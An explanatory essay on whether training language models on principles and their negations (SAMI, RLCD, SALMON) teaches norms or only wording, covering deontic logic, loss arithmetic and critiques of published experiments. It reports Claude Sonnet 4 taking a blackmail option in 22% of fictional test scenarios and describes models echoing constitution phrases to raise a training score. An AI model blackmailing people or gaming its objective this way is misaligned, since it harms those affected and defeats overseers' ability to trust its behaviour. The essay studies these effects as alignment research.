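# Whether Training a Model on Principles and Their Negations Teaches the Norm or Only the Wording

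## The training method and the question it raises

Some methods for aligning language models, or getting them to behave as their developers intend, train a model on a principle together with its opposite. A principle is a sentence about how the model should behave, such as "summaries should be concise" or "do not reveal personal information". Developers pair it with a statement that calls for the reverse and train the model until it responds differently under the two. It is an open question whether a model trained this way has learned the rule that the principle expresses or only the few words that differ between the two texts.

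The answer matters because developers cannot foresee every situation or phrasing. A model that has learned the norm should apply it in new situations, but one that has learned only the wording may fail as soon as someone writes the same principle another way.

### Probabilities and fine-tuning

A language model is a program that computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose a user asks for a stranger's email address, and the model gives the three tokens of a short refusal the probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The refusal then has a probability of 0.01. These products become tiny for replies of normal length, so researchers add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead. The log-probability of this refusal is about −4.6, and a reply with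 a log-probability of −2.3 would be ten times as likely.

These numbers depend on all the text before the reply. If the developers put "do not reveal personal information" above the user's question, the log-probability of a refusal should go up, if the model uses the sentence at all. Contrastive methods use that shift, either directly or through the responses it produces.

A model gets its general abilities from pretraining, in which it learns to predict an enormous amount of text. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller body of material chosen for a purpose. It changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its probabilities, in small steps that make some texts more likely and others less. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example replies. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, and a score determines which kinds become more likely. Both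 procedures favor any parameter change that makes the example replies more likely or raises the score, whether or not that change reflects the rule the developers have in mind.

*Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information* (Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues, 2024) presents SAMI, a method that trains a model to match its responses to the principles in its prompt. The method rests on the hypothesis that a pretrained model already has a weak statistical connection between a principle and the behavior that would satisfy it, and that training strengthens this connection. If this is right, "teaching the norm" may often mean making a model act on something it could already work out, so any test has to include the model before training.

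### How written principles enter training

A constitution is a list of principles that developers give to a model or use to train it. Developers can use it at several points in training.

In the simplest method, developers put the principles above a request in the prompt, collect the reply and fine-tune on it. They often remove the principles before fine-tuning, so that the model learns to reply as if it had read them. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes a pipeline that includes such a stage. gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, answers questions with a constitution in its instructions. The researchers keep the answers and reasoning that are consistent with the constitution, then train on only the questions and answers. Deliberative alignment, a technique for reasoning models, is similar. In the version that *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026)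 describes, a strong model receives a request with the relevant safety policies and writes its reasoning and an answer, and a weaker model trains on both.

Principles can also serve as instructions to a judge, a second model that evaluates responses. In the last stage of the pipeline in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 checks each answer against the constitution, and its verdict is the reward for reinforcement learning. Anthropic worded its 2023 constitution for Claude with a judge in mind. *Living constitutions* (2026) points out that the principles were short directions about which response to prefer, in the form "please choose the response that is ...".

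A preference pair is two responses to the same request, one of them marked as better. A judge can produce one by choosing between the responses. Developers collect many such pairs and use them to train a reward model, which scores responses. They then use those scores to train another model. Constitutional AI, the Anthropic method behind the 2023 document, works this way. A principle can also yield a preference pair without a judge. The developers have a model write one response under the principle and another under its opposite, and they count the first as better.

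The effect of a misreading depends on which model reads the principle. If the principle stays in the prompt, the trained model has to read it correctly. If a judge reads it, the judge's mistakes produce wrong training labels. A model that never sees the principle during training cannot learn to rely on the word "not" in it, though it can still learn to rely on some superficial feature of the responses.

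### One contrast and what a model can learn from it

A contrast pair consists of a principle, such as "do not reveal personal information", and its antithesis, an opposed version such as "reveal personal information when asked". The model receives a request along with one of the two texts. One request that Fränken and colleagues used, from a public collection of dialogues, asks for the email address of the actor Ryan Reynolds. The model should decline under the principle and supply the address, if it can, under the antithesis. Training makes declining more likely under the principle and less likely under the antithesis, and repeats this over many requests.

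The principle and its antithesis share the phrase "reveal personal information", but only the principle contains "do not" and only the antithesis contains "when asked". Each of these differences is a surface cue, a feature of the wording that predicts the right behavior even if the model ignores the meaning. A model can get every training example right by declining whenever its instructions contain "not", by disclosing whenever they contain "when asked", or by learning the norm, which is the rule the principle expresses regardless of wording. The training data cannot distinguish between these three possibilities. A rule that relies on surface cues is called a shortcut if it works on the training data but fails when the cues no longer match the meaning.

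A model that learned the norm and one that learned only the wording respond differently to new wordings. The table shows each model's expected behavior when someone asks for a private email address. The top two rows are the training texts.

| Text in the prompt | Learned the norm | Follows "not" | Follows "when asked" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not reveal personal information | declines | declines | declines |
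| Reveal personal information when asked | discloses | discloses | discloses |
| Keep people's private details to yourself | declines | discloses | declines |
| Do not withhold personal information when asked | discloses | declines | discloses |
| Never reveal personal information, even when asked | declines | discloses | discloses |

A model that learned the norm should therefore behave the same way under a rewording and differently under a true negation, however much or little the wording changes. If it learned the wording, its behavior should track the shared phrases and the little words. One rewording is not enough to tell which it learned, because a model that relies on the phrase "when asked" handles "keep people's private details to yourself" correctly for a bad reason. Only the last row detects both shortcuts. The choice of negation also matters, since "You need not keep personal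 information private" lifts the ban without ordering anyone to disclose, which makes the right behavior less clear.

The norm hypothesis makes predictions about cases as well as texts. A model that learned the norm should protect a patient's diagnosis or the home addresses in a spreadsheet, even if every training request was about email and nobody uses the word "personal". If the model learned to follow principles in general, it should also act correctly on a held-out principle, one that the developers kept out of training and use only for testing, such as "do not give legal advice". However, a model that treats every "do not" as a signal to decline will also seem to generalize well if every held-out principle calls for declining something. Adding "do not refuse lawful requests" to the test would reveal this, because following that principle requires the model to help.

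The Reynolds request shows how little a single good reply establishes. Before SAMI training, mistral-7b, a small open-weight model, already declined the request and suggested other ways to reach the actor. After training, it declined and explained that giving out personal information was outside the scope of its constitution. That constitution told the model to suggest alternatives when a request was illegal, unethical or potentially harmful, and did not mention email addresses. The main thing the training visibly added was the talk about a constitution, even though the trained model's reply looks like a norm applied to a case it does not name.

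Either outcome is plausible. A pretrained model has been trained on a vast amount of ordinary prose containing "not", so it may already be able to interpret negated sentences, and a crude word-spotting rule would then be no easier to learn than the norm itself. But repeating a contrast pair thousands of times in identical wording reinforces any feature that separates its two halves. Using more varied principles should help. Fränken and colleagues expected a more diverse set to prevent overfitting (fitting the particular training examples too closely), and for one experiment they had a model write twenty principles about summaries, each with an antithesis.

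A model may learn something between the norm and the wording. It might handle every paraphrase but fail on a double negative, or learn the norm for some principles and not others. Some of those twenty principles require emojis or pirate talk, which are easy to recognize, while others require objectivity or skepticism, which take judgment to recognize. Privacy belongs with the harder ones, since what counts as personal depends on who is asking and about whom. Averaging results over many principles can hide these differences.

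### What the leading laboratories report

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles for Claude with a long constitution that gives reasons. The company said it wanted models to "apply broad principles rather than mechanically following specific rules", that is, to learn the norm rather than the wording. Claude uses the constitution to produce training data, including documents that help it learn the text, conversations where the text might be relevant, responses in line with it, and rankings of possible responses, which serve the same purpose as preference pairs.

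Later that year, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reported experiments on how far such training generalizes. The researchers placed Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios that offered it an unethical way to reach a goal, such as blackmail, and it took the unethical option 22% of the time on average. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant declines very similar opportunities reduced the rate only to 15%. The researchers then generated new responses with extra instructions in the prompt and removed those instructions before training. These responses more often included reasoning about ethics, and the best version cut the rate to about 3%. A larger dataset of the same kind, with about 85 million tokens, cut it to about 1%. A quite different dataset achieved a similar rate with only 3 million tokens. In that dataset, a user faces the dilemma and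 the assistant gives advice in line with the constitution.

None of these datasets pairs a principle with its negation. The result is still relevant because training on near-copies of the test improved the test score without reducing misbehavior on the team's separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that a model trained on documents about the constitution may memorize it without internalizing it.

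OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that its examples usually show a compliant and a violating response to the same request. If a user requests a business plan for a tobacco company, the compliant response is a plan, and the violating one is a demand that the user first justify the venture ethically. These examples contrast two responses under one principle, not a principle and its negation. OpenAI says one reason its models depart from the Spec is that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then go wrong in new situations. It says deliberative alignment helps but is not a complete solution.

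OpenAI uses a grader model to check compliance with the Spec. In a post on these tests, it reports that the full text of the Spec should in theory be enough for the grader, but that adding a short rubric about the point at issue in each prompt improves accuracy.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 29, 2026, reorganizes the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, writes that models should grasp what people want and not follow instructions word for word. The update also bears on the privacy example, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that the new version puts more emphasis on exposing private personal information as a concern of its highest-level rules. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples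 have overdetermined answers and so fail to teach what the Spec requires in hard cases. A contrast pair that several different rules can satisfy has the same weakness. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI has been exploring new methods for teaching the values and will share results later, and that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

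Neither Anthropic's January announcement nor OpenAI's March account mentions training on a principle and its negation. The laboratories may still do it, since OpenAI says the Spec is not a complete account of its training. Public information about the method comes mainly from research papers, which often use models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The largest model that Fränken and colleagues trained was llama3-70b, which Meta released in April 2024.

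## What the negation of a principle can be

Many statements oppose a ban on revealing personal information. A developer could tell the model to reveal the information when asked, lift the ban without requiring anything, or order the model to publish private details unprompted. Each choice gives the model different examples of wrong behavior, so the antithesis partly determines what the training can teach. The differences are easiest to see with a principle that requires an action, such as "The assistant should mention side effects" for a model that answers questions about medicines.

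### Obligatory, optional and forbidden

Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, has a compact notation for the options. Let p stand for "the assistant mentions side effects" and O(p) for "it is obligatory that p". Then not-O(p) means that the assistant has no duty to mention side effects, while O(not-p) means that it has a duty to leave them out. Permission, P(p), is the absence of a duty to refrain, or not-O(not-p). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) traces definitions of this kind to William of Ockham and Leibniz.

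These four statements make up the deontic square:

| | Mentioning side effects | Leaving them out |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | O(p): must mention | O(not-p): must not mention |
| Permission | P(p): may mention | not-O(p): need not mention |

Statements in diagonally opposite corners are contradictories, which means that exactly one of them is true. If "must mention" is false, "need not mention" is true, and vice versa. The two duties in the top row are contraries, which means that they cannot both be true but can both be false. When both are false, both permissions hold and the assistant is free to choose whether to mention side effects. Each duty implies the permission below it. The square assumes that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden, which may not hold for a constitution whose principles conflict.

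Every act is obligatory, optional or forbidden. "Must not mention" means that mentioning something is forbidden, while "need not mention" means only that it is not obligatory, so it could be either optional or forbidden.

A statement has only one contradictory, apart from rewordings, but it can have many contraries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) gives an example from the philosopher Peter Geach. The contradictory of "every cat detests every dog" is "not every cat detests every dog". Its contraries include "no cat detests every dog" and "there is no dog that every cat detests", which are true in different circumstances. A developer who asks for "the opposite" of a principle lets whoever writes it choose among such contraries.

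### Why "should not" expresses a ban

The obvious English negation of the example is "The assistant should not mention side effects". Readers normally take this as a ban, O(not-p), and not as the contradictory. The two readings differ in scope, the part of the sentence that the negation applies to. The linguist Laurence Horn, in *The Singular Square*, analyzes "you shouldn't go" as "you should [not go]", and "you mustn't go" in the same way. In "you needn't go", the negation applies to the whole duty. This use of "need" requires a negative with that scope, so English speakers do not say "you need leave".

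The bias toward prohibition also appears in other languages. Horn cites a survey in which 325 of 495 languages had a special marker for prohibitions, but finds no matching marker for "need not" in any language. Horn also finds no standard name for "need not" statements and tentatively suggests "exemptives".

Anselm of Canterbury complained about the same habit in Latin about nine centuries ago. *Non debet* literally denies that someone has a duty, but people used it to say that the person had a duty not to act. It was therefore hard to say that a man need not marry without seeming to order him to stay celibate. One explanation is that listeners assume the speaker thinks the man either should marry or should stay single, so when the speaker denies the first, they infer the second. Horn, who also covers this strengthening of negatives in his earlier book *A natural history of negation*, thinks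 this explanation is incomplete. For example, it does not explain why German speakers strengthen a negated "hope" in this way when English speakers usually do not.

Prefixes have a similar effect. "It's not advisable to go alone" may mean only that nobody recommends it, but "it's inadvisable" is always a warning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the grammarian Otto Jespersen's remark that "unwise" means more than "not wise" and comes close to "foolish". Similarly, an "unhelpful" response in an antithesis is probably worse than one that merely fails to help.

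Developers who want the contradictory therefore have to write "need not" deliberately, because a person or model asked only for the opposite will probably write a ban or something stronger.

### One principle against four alternatives

Suppose a user asks the assistant for the usual dose of a medicine. The assistant can volunteer the side effects, or give the dose and describe the side effects only if the user asks. It can also refuse to discuss them even when asked, or claim that there are none. The table shows which of these policies each text allows. Here, "mention" means telling the user what the side effects are. The table doesn't account for any other rules the assistant has, such as a rule against lying.

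| The assistant ... | Volunteers them | Tells only if asked | Refuses to discuss them | Claims there are none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| should mention side effects | allowed | ruled out | ruled out | ruled out |
| need not mention side effects | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| should not mention side effects | ruled out | ruled out | allowed | allowed |
| should hide side effects | ruled out | ruled out | unclear | allowed |
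| should mention side effects if asked | allowed | allowed | ruled out | ruled out |

"Need not mention" is the true contradictory, but it makes an awkward antithesis because volunteering the side effects is acceptable under both texts. A model that always volunteers them makes no mistakes. But contrastive methods such as SAMI reward a model for behaving differently under the two texts, so training on this pair would push the model toward silence under "need not". That would teach it to treat an exemption as a ban, the misreading that bothered Anselm. No single reply can show that the model understood the exemption. A more informative test would show the model one reply that mentions side effects and one that omits them, and ask whether either breaks the rule. The correct answer under "need not" is that neither does.

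The ban, "should not mention", gives a much clearer contrast, because it makes volunteering side effects wrong and refusing to discuss them right. But telling the user about them only on request is wrong under both texts, so the pair gives no basis for ranking that reply above or below the other wrong ones. The pair also cannot teach the difference between declining to discuss side effects and lying about them, because both satisfy the ban.

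"Should hide" is a stronger contrary that invites deception. If most replies written under it deny that the medicine has side effects, a model can tell good replies from bad ones by honesty alone. It might learn never to lie about side effects without learning to bring them up, and then it would violate the original principle whenever a user did not ask.

"Should mention side effects if asked" does not negate the principle that an assistant must always mention side effects. The principle implies this near-paraphrase, because always mentioning side effects includes mentioning them when asked. The two texts differ only when users do not ask. If every training request asks about side effects, both texts call for the same replies, and any label that marks one reply as worse is arbitrary. Requests that ask only about the dose are better, but volunteering the side effects still violates neither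 text unless the labeler reads "if asked" as "only if asked". Many people would read it that way, but two careful labelers could easily disagree.

### The antitheses that researchers use

For SAMI, Fränken and colleagues prompted a model to write principles and, in the same format, "two antitheses that I can use as a contrastive prompt". Most of the antitheses are contraries in new words. "As concise as possible" becomes "lengthy and include unnecessary details", and "objective" becomes "biased and opinionated". A medium-length summary without padding follows neither text in the first pair. In an earlier experiment, the researchers labeled such antitheses "not concise" and "not comprehensive", although the texts describe something more extreme. Horn quotes the nineteenth-century philosopher Christoph Sigwart, who warned that the opposite quality has often "substituted itself unnoticed for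 the mere negation".

None of the antitheses to the twenty summary principles contains the word "not", so these experiments reveal little about whether a model handles that word correctly. However, all twenty principles contain the phrase "as possible", as in "as heavily as possible on emojis", and none of the antitheses does. This surface cue shows the model which half of the pair it is reading, but not what to write.

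Several antitheses prescribe a different style instead of only ruling out the one in the principle. The antithesis of the pirate-jargon principle is "standard, formal language", so a casual summary in plain English follows neither. The antithesis of using emojis is "only text", and the antithesis of humor is a "serious and straightforward" style. One ordinary summary could satisfy all three. These antitheses describe roughly what a model would write anyway, so the training mostly contrasts a special style with the default one.

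The dialogue antithesis that the researchers labeled "not harmless" differs from the principle in several ways at once. Under the principle, the model should suggest detailed alternatives when a request is illegal, unethical or potentially harmful. The antithesis covers every request, calls for a direct and uncensored response, and adds an instruction to disregard ethical and legal integrity. A flat refusal follows neither text, because it offers no alternatives and is not a direct answer. The pair therefore gives no guidance on whether refusing is better than complying, which many people would consider central to harmlessness.

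*RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) has a model write two responses under opposite descriptions, so it needs no judge. It aims to word the descriptions as similarly as possible, so that the responses don't differ in irrelevant ways. In the main illustration, the descriptions differ in a single word, "harmless" or "harmful". They contain no "should", so they negate a quality of the response rather than a duty. Some pairs are close to contradictories, such as "non-toxic" and "toxic". Others are plainly contraries, such as "a very kind person" and "a really evil person", since nearly everyone is neither. A negative prefix marks the good response in "inoffensive" but the bad one in "unethical", so a model that reads the descriptions cannot simply treat negative prefixes as a sign of bad behavior.

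For story outlines, Yang and colleagues matched the wording of the positive and negative texts less closely. One pair contrasts an outline that has "some interesting twists and turns" with a "very generic" one, and in another the negative text introduces an outline on a slightly different topic. An outline can be dull without being generic, and it can stray from the premise without changing the topic.

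*SALMON* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) trains a reward model that takes principles as input, some of them negated. Its Concise principle favors responses that address the task efficiently and succinctly. The negative version says the response should "circumvent directly addressing the task", which is a different fault from being long. If a user asks for the dose of a medicine, a rambling answer that eventually gives it violates both versions, while "I'd rather not say" satisfies the negative one despite being very short. A reward model could therefore separate the two versions perfectly by checking whether the response answers the question, without learning to penalize length.

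The same paper's negation of its Ethical principle is closer to a real ban, though hard to read. It requires the AI to avoid content "free from offensive, discriminatory, or harmful material", which, as a double negative, amounts to a demand for such material. The original principle also includes an instruction not to endorse risky activities, which the negated version omits.

Sun and colleagues show how this negation affects a training label. Two responses receive scores for how well they satisfy Concise, Ethical and Specific. Response A scores 2, 3 and 6, and response B scores 1, 5 and 5. The principle with the largest gap decides the label, which here is Ethical, where B leads by two points. Because the example negates Ethical, B's lead counts in favor of A, and the reward model learns to score A higher. But A would also win if the negation merely lifted the requirement to be ethical,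 since A leads by one point on each of the other principles. This label therefore cannot teach the reward model whether the negation forbids ethical responses or only stops requiring them.

None of these antitheses merely lifts a requirement. Researchers have a practical reason to avoid ones that do, because a method that learns from differences needs two texts that call for different responses. But this means a model can do well on all of these antitheses without having to distinguish "must not" from "need not".

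### Distant opposites and close ones

An extreme antithesis shows a model which direction is better, but not how far to go. Suppose that summaries written under "concise" run to about 40 words and those written under "lengthy" to about 300. A rule that accepts everything under 60 words fits these examples, and so does one that accepts everything under 250. The norm presumably lies between the two, but the examples don't show where. They also don't teach qualities that the pair never mentions. When Yang and colleagues trained a model with only four pairs about harmlessness, GPT-4 judged its responses less harmful than the untrained model's in 81% of comparisons, but many of the responses had nothing to do with the conversation. An irrelevant reply is usually harmless, so the contrast did little to discourage it.

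Closer contrasts would locate the boundary better if someone could label them correctly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that classifiers normally benefit from examples near the boundary, and say their method gives up some of these to get more accurate labels. They give the example of two responses, written under the same prompt, to a user who wants to ruin someone's reputation. Both help the user and neither is clearly better, yet the model acting as judge gave one a 58% chance of being the better response. Training on many such labels would teach the model the judge's noise. This argument assumes there are no human labels, so it is weaker for a small set of close cases that people have checked by hand.

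Principles with similar wording can differ greatly in meaning. "Harmless" and "harmful" look alike but call for very different behavior, so examples are easy to label correctly, but a model can also tell the two principles apart from that one word alone. "Should mention side effects" and "should mention side effects if asked" are close in both wording and meaning, and a model can tell them apart in practice only by working out what the condition changes. Training on "must", "need not" and "must not" versions of the same principle, each in several wordings, would make it less useful for the model to look for particular words. The developers would then have to accept a range of replies under "need not" and stop rewarding the model just for changing its behavior.

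## Training a model to match its responses to a principle

SAMI trains a model without human labels or a judge. Its loss falls when each response is more probable under the constitution used to generate it than under a different one. A response can meet that condition by following the constitution or by repeating its words, and the loss does not distinguish between the two.

### From a written principle to a loss

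For dialogue, Fränken and colleagues used Claude Opus as the "principle writer", which supplies the principles and antitheses, and shortened its text by hand. They combined the two versions of "helpful" with the two versions of "harmless" to make four constitutions.

For each request, the program draws two constitutions at random, and the target model (the one in training) writes a response under each. The model then computes the log-probability of both responses under both constitutions. Suppose the constitutions are the ban on revealing personal information and its antithesis, and the responses are a refusal and a reply that gives the email address. The four log-probabilities might look like this:

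| Text in the prompt | Refusal, written under the ban | Address, written under the antithesis |
|---|---|---|
| Do not reveal personal information | −20 | −22 |
| Reveal personal information when asked | −22 | −20 |

Each response is about 7.4 times as probable under its own text, a gap of 2 nats (units of natural logarithm).

The loss compares these numbers down each column and across each row. The refusal's column shows how probable the refusal is under each text. The ban's share of the column's total probability is 0.88, and the antithesis's share is 0.12. The ban is the correct match for the refusal, so the column's loss is the negative logarithm of the ban's share, or 0.127. It would be zero if the ban's share were 1. Each row compares the two responses under one text, and the rows give the same result because this table is symmetrical. SAMI averages the row and column losses, and training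 adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average.

A model that disclosed under the ban and refused under the antithesis could have exactly the same loss as one that did the reverse, because this calculation doesn't specify which response matches which principle. Training widens whatever difference already exists between the model's responses to the two principles, so the method works only if the pretrained model is already more likely to refuse under the ban than under the antithesis.

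The researchers train in three rounds. Each round restarts from the original model and uses responses from the most recently trained model. The rounds for dialogue took two, four and six gradient steps (updates to the parameters), with 128 requests per step. The final model is therefore only six small updates from the original, which is very little training for learning a new concept.

Longer training can make the model produce gibberish. A nonsense word that appeared under only one constitution would reduce the loss as much as good conduct would. The researchers limit the problem by using few training steps. They also tried directly penalizing changes in the model's behavior, but this did not help in early tests.

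### The bound on mutual information

The loss has an interpretation in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Here the variables are the constitution and the response. If an observer who knows the model's probabilities can always tell from a response which constitution was in the prompt, mutual information is at its maximum. If the response gives no clue, it is zero. An exact calculation would have to cover every possible response, so SAMI raises a lower bound from a family with the name InfoNCE:

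I(Y; C | x) ≥ E [ (1/N) Σⱼ log ( π(yⱼ | x, cⱼ) / ( (1/N) Σₖ π(yⱼ | x, cₖ) ) ) ]

The left side is the mutual information between the response Y and the constitution C for a given request x. On the right, N is the number of constitutions being compared, cⱼ is one of them, and yⱼ is the response the model wrote under it. The term π(yⱼ | x, cⱼ) is the probability of that response when the prompt contains x and cⱼ. The denominator is the average probability of the same response under all N constitutions, indexed by k. The outer sum runs over all the responses, and E is the average over many draws of constitutions and responses.

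This formula corresponds to the columns of the table. The row version keeps the constitution fixed and puts the average over responses in the denominator.

The bound cannot exceed log N, where N is the number of constitutions. The average in the denominator includes the response's own constitution, so it is always at least 1/N of the numerator, and the ratio is therefore at most N. The maximum is 0.693 nats with two constitutions and 1.386 nats, or 2 bits, with four. A model reaches this maximum once its responses fully reveal which of the N texts was in the prompt, and understanding the texts better does not raise the bound further.

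In the example, the bound is log 2 minus the loss, or 0.693 − 0.127 = 0.566 nats. Suppose the refusal opens with "I do not reveal personal information" and the other reply opens with "Since you asked", and that each phrase adds 2 nats to the gap, bringing it to 4 nats. The bound rises to 0.675 nats, 97% of the log 2 ceiling, although the user still gets the same refusal or the same address.

The echoed phrase also weakens the training signal. The share of probability on the wrong constitution determines how strongly an example pushes the model to widen the gap. The echo cuts that share from 0.119 to 0.018, so the example loses about 85% of its influence. This keeps the echo from growing indefinitely, but it also removes most of the pressure to improve the conduct. The example would now do little to fix a refusal that was clumsy or left out a useful alternative.

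### Dialogue and summaries

In the first experiment, Fränken and colleagues trained mistral-7b on opening requests from HH-RLHF, a public dialogue dataset from Anthropic. They tested the model on 250 requests from the dataset's helpfulness section and 250 from its harmlessness section. They showed GPT-4 the constitution, the request and two responses in random order, and asked which response was more aligned with the principles.

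After three rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's response to the original model's in 66% of the helpfulness comparisons and 77% of the harmlessness ones. The trained model also slightly outperformed mistral-7b-instruct, a version of the original model with extensive conventional fine-tuning, winning 54% of the comparisons on helpfulness and 57% on harmlessness. With 250 comparisons the standard error is about 3 points, so the 54% could easily be due to chance.

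In the second experiment, the models had to write summaries of Reddit posts that were both concise and comprehensive. The researchers wanted to know whether a weak model could write the principles for a stronger one, so they compared principles from mistral-7b-instruct with those from Claude Opus. They trained mistral-7b and the larger mixtral-8x7b on each set.

| Trained model | Principle writer | Win rate against its own base model | Win rate against mistral-7b-instruct |
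|---|---|---|---|
| mistral-7b | mistral-7b-instruct | 71% | 47% |
| mistral-7b | Claude Opus | 70% | 44% |
| mixtral-8x7b | mistral-7b-instruct | 63% | 65% |
| mixtral-8x7b | Claude Opus | 62% | 68% |

Which model wrote the principles made almost no difference, although the two sets look very different. The weak model wrote that summaries should be "brief and to the point, avoiding unnecessary details". Claude's version is a long sentence about succinct language, repetition, wordiness and the reader's ability to grasp the main ideas quickly. Evidently the training does not depend on a particular wording of "concise".

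That still leaves open whether a model trained on one wording follows the other. The researchers could have tested this, since they had two models trained on different expressions of the same two norms, but they report each model's results only with the constitutions it trained on. Swapping the constitutions would have directly tested, with little extra work, whether the model learned the norm or the wording.

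The trained model can also beat the base model because training fixed a general fault. In one sample, the original mistral-7b summarized a post about a jealous girlfriend by repeating the same sentence until it ran out of space, while the trained model wrote an ordinary summary. Any judge would prefer the trained model's summary, regardless of the constitution's principle on concision.

### The unit of the reported bounds

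Fränken and colleagues report that before training the bound was 1.27 for helpfulness requests and 1.91 for harmlessness requests, but they do not give a unit. The figures are probably in bits. Training compared two constitutions at a time, but these measurements used all four, so the maximum is 2 bits, or 1.386 nats, and 1.91 would be too high in nats.

On that assumption, the untrained models compare as follows. The summary figures are for principles from the weak writer.

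| Model and task | Bound before training | Share of the 2-bit ceiling | Win rate against the base model after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| mistral-7b, helpfulness | 1.27 | 63.5% | 66% |
| mistral-7b, harmlessness | 1.91 | 95.5% | 77% |
| mistral-7b, summaries | 0.10 | 5% | 71% |
| mixtral-8x7b, summaries | 0.19 | 9.5% | 63% |

On harmlessness requests, the untrained model's responses already showed almost perfectly which constitution it had been given. Training could raise the bound by at most 0.09 bits, yet the win rate rose the most on these requests. On summaries, the bound for the untrained mistral-7b was barely above zero, and its final win rate was similar. The bound evidently measures something other than how well a model follows its principles, at least as GPT-4 judges it.

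The figures are also not strict estimates of mutual information. The formula assumes that responses are sampled randomly from the model's own probabilities, but the researchers always took the most probable next token. Responses chosen this way tend to be especially likely under their own constitution, which inflates the figures. But this inflation cannot explain a value of 1.91 nats, because the ceiling follows from the arithmetic for any set of responses.

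### Held-out principles

The third experiment offers the best evidence that SAMI teaches more than particular words. Fränken and colleagues trained llama3-70b on fifteen of the twenty summary principles and kept five for testing. For each post, they picked two principles at random and chose either the principle or its antithesis in each case, so the model saw many combinations.

The trained model won 60% of comparisons with the original model on constitutions made from the fifteen training principles, and 63% on constitutions made from the five held-out ones. A second version, which wrote out some reasoning before each summary, won 68% and 67%, respectively. Neither version showed the drop on held-out principles that one would expect from a model that had memorized its training principles.

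The held-out principles asked for satirical, philosophical, motivational, analytical and sarcastic summaries. A model that had only learned to react to "pirate" or "emojis" would not have learned how to respond to "philosophical". To improve on the held-out principles, the model had to use what it had learned about the new adjectives before this training, which supports the view that it learned the norm.

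The test is easier than it sounds because satirical and sarcastic summaries resemble the humorous and skeptical ones in the training set. All five held-out principles also have the familiar form "as ... as possible", so the model could do well by exaggerating whatever adjective appears there. This would take more than responding to particular words, since the model would have to know what the adjective means. But the model might fail on "keep some distance from the poster's version of events", which calls for something like skepticism without using that form.

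A third possibility is that the model learned to pay more attention to its prompt. The original llama3-70b was a base model without instruction training, so it had plenty of room to improve at this. The version with reasoning encourages the same habit, because its prompt starts the model's reasoning with "The constitution states that". A model with this habit would do better on almost any new principle, even a badly reworded one, without having learned a particular norm from the contrasts. The researchers suggest a comparison with the instruction-trained llama3-70b as future work. That comparison would help show how much of the gain comes from closer attention to the prompt.

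### Outputs that repeat the constitution

In the sample dialogues, the trained model repeats the constitution's wording, as the arithmetic favors. The constitution calls for "detailed and insightful" responses, and when a user asks how to make a pumpkin pie, the model introduces "a detailed and insightful recipe for a delicious pumpkin pie". The recipe is no more detailed than the original model's. Both have six steps, and the trained model's has eight ingredients instead of nine because it replaces evaporated milk and sugar with condensed milk.

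Another user asks for pranks to play with a pen. The original model refuses. The trained model starts with a thank-you, says "As per the constitution, I cannot provide specific suggestions for illegal or unethical pranks", and then lists five harmless ideas, the first and fifth of which are the same. The response echoes the constitution, but the model's behavior has also changed in the intended direction, since the constitution included an instruction to suggest alternatives.

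That change has another possible cause. Fränken and colleagues removed responses that began with "I'm sorry" from the training data to keep the model from overfitting to evasive answers. The original model's replies about pens and Ryan Reynolds both begin with those words. The filter could have made such openings rarer even if the model had learned nothing about alternatives from the constitution.

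Other samples are harder to explain as copied wording. When asked how to pick a lock, the original model gives instructions, while the trained model declines and recommends a locksmith without using any distinctive phrase from its constitution. Under a constitution that asks for a minimalist summary, the trained llama3-70b reduces a post to "Person feels confused after long-term relationship. Wants advice on how to flirt/date." This summary is plainly shorter than the original model's and doesn't repeat the principle. The pirate summaries are an intermediate case. The original model already wrote like a pirate, and the trained model mostly uses more pirate phrases, which satisfies the principle and makes the response easier to identify.

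The samples therefore show both effects, sometimes in the same response. The researchers did not count echoes, so the samples do not show how common each effect is. They also did not check whether removing the echoes would change GPT-4's verdicts. GPT-4 was given the constitution when it compared responses, so it may have treated phrases such as "detailed and insightful" or "as per the constitution" as evidence of compliance. The win rates would have been easier to interpret if the researchers had given GPT-4 a reworded constitution or deleted the borrowed phrases first.

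Making responses longer can also separate them without improving them. If each token is on average 0.02 nats more likely under the right constitution, a 100-token response has a gap of 2 nats and a 200-token response has a gap of 4, so the longer response gets the higher bound. Length is also a problem for the row comparison, whose derivation assumes that all the responses are equally probable overall. That cannot be true when one constitution calls for brevity and the other for padding, because a 300-word summary is normally far less probable than a 40-word one under either constitution.

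Responses became longer during the dialogue training. Fränken and colleagues attribute this to how the loss normalizes its scores, and compare it to a similar bias in direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train a model on preference pairs. Because GPT-4 tends to favor long responses, they calculated one win rate for cases where the trained model's response was longer than the original's and another for cases where it was not, then averaged the two. The 66% and 77% win rates include this correction, so length alone does not explain them.

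For summaries, where the principles asked for concision, the responses became shorter instead. This counts against the idea that the loss always pushes the model toward the same superficial features. The wording of the principle somewhat influenced what the model learned, in this case in the right direction.

### Mutual Information Preference Optimization

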